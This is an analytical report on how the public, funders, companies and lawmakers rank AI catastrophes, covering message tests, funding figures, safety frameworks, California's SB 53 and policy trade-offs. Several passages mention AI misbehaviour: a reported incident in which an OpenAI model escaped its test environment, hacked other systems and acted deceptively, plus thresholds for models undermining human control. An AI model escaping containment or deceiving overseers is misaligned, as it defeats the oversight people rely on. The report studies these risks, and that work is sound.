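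People can also respond differently from how they say they would. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a late-2024 experiment with 11,418 respondents in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some saw a fictional politician's statement about AI and automation, one version of which warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions. This pessimistic version raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64% in the control group, and made people more likely to mention job losses as a reason.

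But the pessimistic statement didn't make people more willing to sign a petition, and the optimistic and balanced versions reduced willingness by about 3 points. Almost 43% of all respondents said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% did so on Change.org. Trippenbach and colleagues found a possible reason in their focus groups, where people cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs can therefore rank above others without getting many people to act.

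### Whether the 2025 message test still holds

By autumn 2026, far more people seemed worried about human survival than the message test might suggest, including almost three-quarters of the Americans in the Quinnipiac University poll. This is consistent with the test, because people can worry about extinction and still find a message about their children more compelling. Concern about losing control of AI was already common in 2025, when existential risk came last among the messages, and most of the voters in Jain's poll who thought extinction likely did not treat AI as a priority.

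A series of focus groups provides better evidence of change. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests that the messaging firm Engagious ran with liberal and conservative men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reactions as they hear a script. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

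In August the firm replaced the warnings with an account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded speculative in July now seemed plausible to them.

The groups were small, and the incident may not fully explain the greater worry, because the script changed in other ways too. The August version added an acknowledgment that AI risk sounded like science fiction, and it described AI as "dehumanizing" instead of as making people "dumber". Greater worry also affected policy views less than one might expect, because participants in July had already supported the proposed safeguards whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

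Political identity also seems to affect who changes their mind. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI, so the advances alone can't explain the difference. Liberals may have trusted the people giving the warnings more, as they did in the July focus groups.

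Messages about jobs and children would probably still outperform messages about extinction if somebody repeated the message test today, because they concern people's own lives. Engagious also recommends starting with present problems. The paper on the test went further and argued that much of the public might be incapable of engaging with warnings of extinction. That claim looks weaker now, because the study predates the first widely reported case of an AI system escaping a test and attacking another company.

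### Psychological explanations

People who rank extinction low may simply think it is unlikely. Researchers have also proposed several psychological reasons why people might underrate it, but most of the evidence for these comes from research on topics other than AI.

**Ease of recall**, the tendency to judge likelihood by how easily examples come to mind, has the most support. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very rare even after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, when newspapers covered the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" also rose. The August 2026 focus groups fit this pattern, since one real example had an effect that famous names had not.

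Voters' views on automation may also fit this pattern. Jain reports that they opposed banning it in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most exposure to AI. However, none of this evidence isolates memory as the cause. People might search for suicides because the news is about suicides, and might become more afraid after an incident because the incident is good evidence of danger.

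Ease of recall must also involve more than having a mental picture. Participants in the August focus groups readily mentioned *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. These stories make an AI takeover easy to imagine but may also make it seem like fiction, whereas a real case gives people a reason to believe it could happen.

**Insensitivity to scale** means that concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, 25 people read short news summaries in a brain scanner. Their neural responses grew with the amount of money at risk but shrank as the number of lives at risk in their own country grew. The sample was small, and none of the summaries were about AI.

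The evidence is mixed on whether people are insensitive to scale when they rate AI risks. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated the impact of catastrophe about the same as that of present harms. This is consistent with insensitivity to scale, though equal ratings on a ten-point scale don't prove that people think the harms are equally bad. But the voters and experts whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed gave existential risks higher impact ratings than economic ones.

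When Coleman and colleagues made the scale of extinction vivid by having people first think about a risk to a single city, people's priorities barely changed. Answers could range from −3 for present problems to +3 for extinction, and they averaged 0.64, compared with 0.54 in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. This suggests that insensitivity to scale isn't the main reason people give extinction low priority.

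**Avoidance of death** is the least convincing explanation. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their existing beliefs and reject threatening messages. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that this is why warnings such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" get attention but not support. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this effect with AI.

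*Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) casts some doubt on terror management theory. It reports five studies in which people wrote about their own death or about another subject, such as watching television. The theory predicts that people who write about their own death will judge an essay criticising the United States more harshly. This effect did not appear, and the pooled results were not significantly different from zero. One study was designed to test whether writing about the end of humanity works like writing about one's own death, but it could not make the comparison because writing about one's own death had no detectable effect.

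Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, combined 64 results on whether reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. They found a small-to-medium effect, but in several analyses it was no longer significant after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Many older studies support the theory, and Treger and colleagues don't reject it. But Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about catastrophe made people take the risk more seriously. Messages about children also did well in a test where focus groups kept bringing up teenagers who had died. Perhaps only thoughts of one's own death put people off, but nobody has shown this for AI.

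**Distance** covers time, place and how far an event seems from a person's own life. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tried to reduce it by having people work with an AI system to write stories about themselves. In one experiment's stories, cuts to medical training made the participant wait 14 months to see a specialist. In the other's, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the participant's daily life. Control groups read an expert's story on the same subject or wrote with the system about something unrelated.

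The personal stories made both risks feel closer than the experts' stories did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Compared with unrelated writing, they shifted attitudes to satellite security by 0.67 standard deviations, but attitudes to science funding by only 0.10, which could be chance. The effects tended to be larger among people who knew less about the subject. Making an AI takeover feel personal might therefore increase concern without changing what people want done about it, though neither experiment was about AI risk.

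Distance in time can also be a good reason to worry less. Someone who expects mass unemployment in five years and uncontrollable AI in forty has more time to prepare for the second. But thinking about the distant future can also raise extinction in a ranking, as the long-term reminder did in the experiments by Schubert and colleagues. Trippenbach and colleagues also blame a common tendency to underestimate exponential growth, which could make rapid progress in AI seem unrealistic. They cite general studies of this bias but don't test whether it affects beliefs about AI.

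### Hearing the arguments

A long discussion might have a larger effect than a headline, which takes seconds to read. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end.

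*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but the survey offered only seven ranges, and this was a move from one range to the next. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer.

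| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their views most, as participants less familiar with the topic tended to in the story-writing experiments. People who already know the arguments have less to learn from hearing them again. The fall among experts comes from just two people and could be due to chance.

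The audience was far from typical, since they had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and their estimates were high before it began. Only about half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys, and those who disliked the talk may have been less likely to fill in the second. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous survey. There was no control group, and Soares and Kestin wrote up the results themselves. Kestin raised objections, but nobody gave a talk for the other side, so the event can't show how people respond to a balanced debate.

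The survey also didn't ask about any other AI catastrophe, so it can't show whether anyone's ranking changed. If severity stayed the same, the average rise in likelihood would increase the expected harm by about 13%, which would reverse a ranking only if two outcomes already had nearly equal expected harm. For someone who started at 2%, the same rise of 6.4 percentage points would make the expected harm more than four times as large. A persuasive talk could therefore change the rankings of sceptics far more than those of people already alarmed, but probably few sceptics attended.

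## How rankings shape which threats get money and safeguards

Most charitable money for AI dangers appears to go to keeping AI systems under human control, while Britain's newest public money goes mainly to biological and cyber threats. Experts rank concentration of power high, but it has hardly any dedicated funding. Funding therefore depends only partly on rankings. It also depends on which dangers funders can measure, which ones they already work on, and whether they can find people to do the work.

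### How the largest funder chooses

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest charitable funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* lists much the same three criteria as 80,000 Hours: importance (how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply), neglectedness (how little money and attention it gets from others) and tractability (whether more money would bring significant progress).

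A ranking of catastrophes affects this method through the importance criterion. Over the past decade, Coefficient Giving has given importance significantly more weight and tractability somewhat less, partly because its staff found it hard to predict which problems would become solvable. This change favours work on whichever outcomes look worst. Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals, as copied on Longterm Wiki, begins a list of extreme risks with the "permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity by misaligned AI". That entry combines two outcomes, so it doesn't show which one the funder thinks is worse.

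Neglectedness can be a reason to fund a smaller problem over a bigger one. Coefficient Giving uses the example of cancer, which kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times as much research money. That is roughly twelve times as much money per death.

Even a threat that does well on all three criteria can wait years for money from Coefficient Giving. Staff first interview experts and read background material, then write a longer review and sometimes make trial grants. If the area still looks promising, they hire someone to lead it, but they delay entering if they can't find the right person. Coefficient Giving also divides its money between several moral outlooks instead of following a single ranking, so it funds global health and farm animal welfare as well as AI safety.

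### What charities spend

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, reports funding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The organisation expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026.

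Much of the AI money is for preventing misalignment. The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that researches how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Redwood Research will get more than $70 million over two years. But a three-year grant of $68 million went to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and its economic effects. That work could help with several threats, so not all of the $1 billion counts as spending on misalignment.

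Even the totals are uncertain. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) counts $409 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 by adding two of its funds together. The main AI fund's public database shows $324 million for that year, less than the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reported. The database also leaves out some of the biggest grants of 2026.

Manifund's estimates for thirteen funders add up to about $1.85 billion in 2026, of which Coefficient Giving provides more than half. The total includes some money twice because funders also give to one another. The funders are also less independent than they appear. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and most of the rest comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

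*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts that fund's previous round by cause, using the websites of the 89 organisations it supported. By this count, about $29.4 million went to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity. The post doesn't divide the AI money by threat. In 2026 the fund split its main round into Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks, and the Freedom track recommended $31 million, against an earlier estimate of $2–4 million. The tracks are not categories of threat, so the $31 million doesn't measure spending against dictatorship.

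Few funders mention concentration of power by name. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin lists it as one of six areas that will share €50 million over three to seven years. An equal split would give concentration of power between €1.2 million and €2.8 million a year. Other funders probably pay for such work as part of AI governance, but they don't publish a separate figure.

Labour disruption has a clearer budget. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba commit an initial $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The money will pay for better measurement of AI's economic effects, help for displaced workers, and research on what to do if wages stop reaching most people. The options include taxing capital more heavily, creating public wealth funds, and giving citizens more say over the institutions that shape the economy, so some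 of the labour money is also meant to prevent a loss of human agency.

In June 2026 the same foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for other AI dangers, according to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*. The money covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of these grants, so outsiders can't tell how much each danger will get.

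### What governments spend

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £165 million for defence against biological threats, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect them. Another £130 million will go to two cyber defence programmes. The AI Security Institute, which tests powerful AI models for the government, will get an extra £120 million. Research into how AI will change jobs will get £10 million a year.

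The institute studies several dangers, so its budget can't be counted as spending on any one of them. The science ministry, DSIT, had already planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. HM Treasury didn't say how many years the extra £120 million would cover. If the government spread it evenly over those four years, the yearly budget would rise by half, to £90 million.

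Comparing only new AI money also makes the government look less prepared for unemployment than it is. The small sum for jobs pays for research, while existing budgets pay for unemployment benefits and job centres, and spending on benefits would rise automatically if people lost their jobs.

The American equivalent of the institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much smaller. The website Granted AI puts the centre's Senate appropriation at $6 million, while the British institute's 2025/26 budget was about $89 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorise funding. Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

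The table brings together the clearest figures for each threat.

| Threat | Identifiable money | Why the figure is imprecise |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Part of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026 | The total includes security, training and general research |
| Biological misuse | Over $150 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026; £165 million from Britain | The same work protects against natural pandemics |
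| Cyber misuse | £130 million from Britain | Better defences also stop hackers who don't use AI |
| Labour disruption | $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation; £10 million a year from Britain | Some of the money is for sharing power and ownership |
| Concentration of power | Part of GTR's €50 million | Most funders don't report it separately |

These sums cover different periods, and some are promises rather than payments. They also leave out what AI companies spend on the safety of their own models, which could be large. Some projects draw on all three sources. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, for example, is a fund of more than £27 million whose backers include charities, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

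### Which dangers companies test for

AI companies rank dangers when they decide what to test for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework with thresholds for dangerous abilities, and each commits to stronger safeguards if a model reaches a threshold. The companies revise these frameworks often, so the table compares the versions in force at the end of 2025.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
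|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Monitored, no threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Models that could undermine human control | No separate threshold | Under study, no threshold | Early, exploratory thresholds |
| Large-scale manipulation of people | No threshold | No threshold | Threshold |
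| Mass unemployment | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
| Permanent dictatorship | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The thresholds for AI research partly address the risk of AI takeover. A model that can automate research could help build much more capable successors, perhaps faster than people could check them. Once a model could do the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic's framework required the company to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

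OpenAI's April 2025 framework set a threshold for a danger only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" meant the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Mass unemployment could easily do that much damage, but it fits the last criterion badly because it would probably arrive over months or years, and governments could do something about it.

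A permanent dictatorship by definition cannot be undone, but the risk that a model would help create one is hard to measure. A company can test whether its model helps a novice through the steps of making a pathogen. The danger of a coup depends much more on who controls the model and what soldiers, judges and officials would do. A company could test its model for secret loyalties to the company's own leaders, but those leaders would be in charge of the test.

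### What the law counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

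- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. It covered weapons of mass destruction and serious crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. The governor signed the bill that December, after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it to follow California's law more closely.

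These definitions include a violent AI takeover and an engineered pandemic, but exclude most of the slower or more political outcomes. Unemployment is not a single incident, a lost salary is not damage to property, and gradual disempowerment involves no incident. A human takeover could also fall outside California's definition if nobody died. A model that helped its owner seize power would be obeying its user, so it would not have escaped control, and the owner's supervision would count as human oversight.

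Lawmakers may have left these outcomes out because other laws deal with them. Staging a coup is already a crime, and employment law and welfare cover job losses. So the definitions are weak evidence of what lawmakers think is worst. But they affect what companies have to write about, and a company could comply with SB 53 without considering whether its models might help someone become a dictator.

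The definitions also weigh money against lives differently from the 2026 Delphi study, whose scale treated a loss of $100 billion as equal to a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. California's limits equate $1 billion with 50 people killed or badly hurt, which implies $20 million per person, and New York's original limits imply $10 million. A given financial loss therefore counts as equal to far more deaths in the study than in either law.

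### Whether rankings cause these choices

The British package fits the experts' ranking better than the public's. Weapons and cyberattacks were the Delphi panel's most common top concern, and biological and cyber defence got a total of £295 million. Jobs are near the bottom of the package, although the public's ranking would put them near the top and HM Treasury mentions workers' fears about AI replacing them. The fit with the experts' ranking is imperfect, because power centralization came second with them and got no funding line of its own.

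Recent events may have influenced the government more than either ranking did. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the package to security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, which had put governments under pressure to act. A government also already knows how to buy biological and cyber defence, but it doesn't know how to buy a check on its own power, and ministers have less reason to want one.

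Coefficient Giving spent 5.6 times as much on AI as on biosecurity in 2024 and 5.4 times as much in 2025, while its spending on each more than doubled. Because the ratio hardly changed, a new ranking of the two threats can't explain the growth. Coefficient Giving says it spent more because its staff now think AI that transforms society may arrive sooner, and because they expect new donors and want organisations to be ready to use the money. It also simplified approvals, and one $10 million grant took only 12 days from the first conversation. Only the first reason is a change in beliefs about the danger, and it concerns how soon such AI will arrive, not how bad the outcome would be.

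A funder's existing programmes also affect which threats get money. An article by Coefficient Giving in the Stanford Social Innovation Review compares these programmes to a streetlight, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys where the light is best. Staff who specialise in AI alignment will meet other alignment researchers and hear about their projects, while a good plan for preventing dictatorship may never reach anyone who could fund it. But funders can change direction. According to the post on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, the fund used to spread its money more widely, with more for nuclear risk, and shifted towards AI as the technology advanced. The author offers this as an impression, having analysed the earlier years less thoroughly.

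Donors' moral views provide the best evidence that rankings affect budgets. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that plans to give up to $100 million in 2026 across all its causes, has three priorities within AI safety: misuse, the welfare of AI systems, and cooperation between advanced AI systems. An opinion poll would be very unlikely to produce that list, because it makes sense only to someone who already holds particular views about which beings matter and what could go wrong.

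One donor's views can also spread through the field. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues that many of Coefficient Giving's grantees have no other funder who could take over if it left. Such grantees have a strong reason to work on whatever their main funder ranks highest. Coefficient Giving is trying to bring in more donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it gave that year came from people other than Tuna and Moskovitz.

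Commercial interest is hardest to separate from sincere concern. The OpenAI Foundation gains when OpenAI does well, and its programmes address several of the complaints people make about AI companies. Fortune (2026) noted that the foundation presented its giving plans while lawsuits alleged that chatbots worsened mental health crises and communities worried about the electricity costs of data centres. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announces further grants from the company itself to 14 independent projects on economic opportunity and resilience.

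None of the foundation's four resilience areas covers concentration of power, the danger in which a company like OpenAI might be the culprit. You would expect that omission if commercial interest had shaped the list. However, the foundation's economic programme will study higher taxes on capital and on unusually large profits, and such taxes could cost OpenAI a great deal. Young people's mental health and job losses are also real problems that a disinterested funder might choose.

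Some funders try to remove the conflict of interest. Since October 2026, Coefficient Giving's default has been to donate its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial stake in the policies it supports. The Astralis Foundation, which hopes to raise about $100 million in 2026, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

### Why a lower-ranked threat can deserve the next dollar

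In the earlier example with invented numbers, a jobs programme prevented more harm than a safety programme that cost the same, although extinction ranked higher. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, helps to explain how often this might happen by turning two of the funder's criteria into quantities that multiply:

**good done per dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ dollars)**

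The first two parts are importance and tractability. The post replaces neglectedness with "crowdedness", the amount of money a problem already gets. As a problem becomes more crowded, the best projects get funding, and each further dollar usually solves a smaller share of what remains.

In an invented example, misalignment has an expected harm of 6 and gets $1 billion a year, while permanent dictatorship has an expected harm of 1 and gets $20 million. Suppose each doubling of spending on a threat removes 5% of its original expected harm.

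| Threat | Cost of doubling the budget | Harm prevented | Harm prevented per $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | $1 billion | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Permanent dictatorship | $20 million | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Doubling the misalignment budget prevents six times as much harm as doubling the dictatorship budget, but costs fifty times as much. A dollar spent on preventing dictatorship therefore does about eight times as much good as one spent on misalignment, although dictatorship ranks far lower.

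The advantage of funding work to prevent dictatorship shrinks as that work gets more money. Once its budget reaches about $167 million, a sixth of the misalignment budget, the next dollar does equal good in either area. The ranking still matters because it determines this final balance. Misalignment has six times the expected harm, so it should end up with six times the money, not fifty times.

The example assumes that both problems respond equally well to money. If nobody has a workable plan for preventing dictatorship, the first $20 million might achieve nothing. 80,000 Hours has also warned that badly executed plans could backfire. Coefficient Giving now gives tractability less weight, partly because early money can turn a hopeless-looking problem into a solvable one, as it has seen with the movement to build more housing in American cities.

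People may also be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving's main limit is staff time, and it sees more promising projects in AI safety and biosecurity than people to work on them. An expert in constitutional law might do far more to prevent a dictatorship than to solve alignment, whichever ranks higher.

Timing can also be a reason to fund work on a lower-ranked threat first. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that some problems can wait because AI systems that share human goals could one day solve them for us. Other problems need attention sooner. For example, countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will lead in AI, but once one country is ahead, it would have little reason to sign. A funder who thinks misalignment is the greater danger might still fund work on such an agreement now, because alignment research will be possible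 in a few years and the agreement may not be.

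## What the rankings imply for policy trade-offs

Rankings matter for policy partly because some of the biggest proposals reduce one danger and raise another. An authority strong enough to stop anyone from building dangerous AI might also be strong enough to rule for ever, and a country that slows down to make its AI safe might lose its lead to a dictatorship. People who agree on all the probabilities can therefore support opposite policies if they disagree about which catastrophe is worse.

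### Policies that lower one danger and raise another

**Pausing or slowing development** is mainly a way to prevent AI takeover and the extinction that might follow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. The draft treaty would ban training any model with more than 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. It would also ban clusters of more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

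They think a halt would also reduce misuse and mass unemployment, so people who don't fear misaligned AI might support it too. They concede that it would mean giving up many of AI's benefits and the American lead, and that it would open some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course carries a greater risk of that.

The case for the treaty depends partly on ranking loss of control to AI as less reversible than extreme concentration of power, which its proponents include among the dangers that humanity can probably survive. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship could answer that humanity might survive one without ever recovering from it. The treaty might also help a would-be dictator, because it would restrict some research, have intelligence agencies search for hidden chips, and put a council with two founding members in charge.

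**A single government project** would bring the most advanced AI development into one program. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the United States would need such a project to protect its models from spies and stay ahead of China. A joint international project could instead remove the need to race. Scher and colleagues object that no regulator or international body knows how to align advanced AI either.

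The main drawback is a higher risk of human takeover. The secret council in 80,000 Hours' fictional scenario began as a government project, and its members ended up able to seize power. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that a rival state might respond to a national crash programme with sabotage.

**Releasing model weights openly** has roughly the opposite effects. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without its developer's permission. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in 2024 that open release would stop a few companies from holding all the power. But terrorists can download the weights too, and nobody can take them back after release. If Michael Huemer is right that technology will one day let a single person destroy humanity cheaply, open release could bring that day closer. Someone who thinks humanity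 would recover from an engineered pandemic but not from a dictatorship has more reason to favour open weights than someone who fears the pandemic most.

Racing a rival state is supposed to prevent domination by that state. Fortune reports that President Donald Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. Scher and colleagues accept part of this argument. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up after only about six months of an American pause, so they want both countries to stop.

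Racing leaves less time to make AI safe, so it probably raises the risk of AI takeover. It also might not lower the risk of dictatorship much, because a winner with an overwhelming lead could become the dictator. Anyone arguing for racing therefore has to judge how much worse one country's domination would be than another's.

### The break-even calculation

Suppose a policy, such as a halt enforced by a powerful world authority, would cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 3% but raise the chance of permanent dictatorship from 2% to 5%. Someone who judges by expected harm should support it only if:

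**0.02 × severity of extinction > 0.03 × severity of dictatorship**

Dictatorship must therefore be less than two thirds as bad as extinction. The table shows the result at three severity ratios, this time with the severity of dictatorship divided by that of extinction.

| Severity ratio of dictatorship to extinction | Harm prevented | Harm added | Net effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.014 less harm | Adopt |
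| 0.67 | 0.020 | 0.020 | None | Neither |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.010 more harm | Reject |

In the earlier comparison of invented regimes, a mild permanent dictatorship was 0.4 times as bad as extinction, a harsh one 0.9 times and a cruel one 1.5 times. The policy passes for the mild dictatorship but not for the other two. The mostly mild mix of regimes in that comparison was 0.61 times as bad as extinction, so the policy would only just pass.

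The probabilities can matter even more than the ratio. The break-even point is the fall in extinction risk divided by the rise in dictatorship risk, and neither number is known with any precision:

| Fall in extinction risk | Rise in dictatorship risk | Break-even ratio | Verdict at 0.2 | Verdict at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 1 point | 4 | Adopt | Adopt |
| 2 points | 3 points | 0.67 | Adopt | Reject |
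| 0.5 points | 5 points | 0.1 | Reject | Reject |

Two people with severity ratios of 0.2 and 1 disagree only in the middle row. The break-even ratio varies 40-fold across the table, while their severity ratios differ only fivefold. Real estimates can vary even more. Bryan Caplan's guess at the probability of a lasting totalitarian world government changed 250-fold depending on how many countries there would be.

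A person who is uncertain can still do the calculation by averaging over the estimates they find plausible. But the answer may then depend more on whose estimates they trust than on how bad they think dictatorship is. Uncertainty also makes reversible policies more attractive. A halt that expires unless governments renew it gives them a chance to correct a mistake, provided the authority enforcing it would step down.

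### How much safety a slowdown buys

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, analyzes a case in which the conclusion can reverse depending on one unknown number. The paper's economic model covers the period between AI that can do all software engineering and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, which would last 18 months at full speed. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of irreversibly losing control of AI below about 1% and to delay progress by no more than 12 months, because a longer delay might let a rival take the lead.

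The scenario uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which put the risk of catastrophe at 75% if development went at full speed. Without any protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving would take 2.9 months even with all the company's computing power, or about 17 months altogether. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12-month delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

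One policy puts all computing power into safety research first, then repeats the original development path. As computing power grows, the policy gives that path only the share it needs and spends the rest on more safety research. This leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe even when safety research is not much more productive than the minimum. Customers lose 13% of the value they would otherwise get over five years, including all of the value from the first two years.

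Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If the research turned out to be too unproductive, the regulator would have to break one promise, and which one would depend on whether it feared AI takeover or a rival's victory more. Gan's model can't be used to make that choice, because it represents the rival only as a deadline and doesn't include how bad the rival's victory would be.

Slowing AI development can also add danger. Some risk comes from each step to a more capable model, and some comes from every month a dangerous model is in use. A slower pace leaves the risk from each step unchanged but adds months of exposure, so the extra time has to yield enough safety research to compensate.

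### Growth against extinction

The other major cost of caution is the loss or delay of AI's benefits. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much extinction risk those benefits could justify. In the simplest model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as:

**growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk > value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption**

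The left side is 10. American policymakers' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year, so the right side starts at 6. Because 6 is less than 10, using the AI is worthwhile. As people grow richer, the right side rises, because they already have most of what money can buy and have more to lose by dying.

How quickly the right side rises depends on how much people gain from extra income. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, the right side takes 40 years to reach 10. By then people are 55 times as rich, and humanity has taken a one-in-three risk of extinction. If well-being instead levels off towards a ceiling, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a total risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% rather than 1%, the left side is 5 and society should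 never start. Jones chose the 1% and 2% yearly risks for illustration.

A second model has a single risk of extinction at the moment people introduce the AI. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| How extra income affects well-being | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited income | Unlimited income and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds about the same | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
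| Levels off | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Levels off faster | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If well-being levels off as wealth grows, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because a person who has everything money can buy can still gain from another century of life.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. It lowers the risk if AI only makes people richer, because extinction then counts as a greater loss. If AI also lets everyone live twice as long, every later generation gains, and in one version of the model society should accept a risk above 90%. The model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, but Jones grants that many people think the chance of extinction is worse. People who hold that view should accept less risk than the table suggests.

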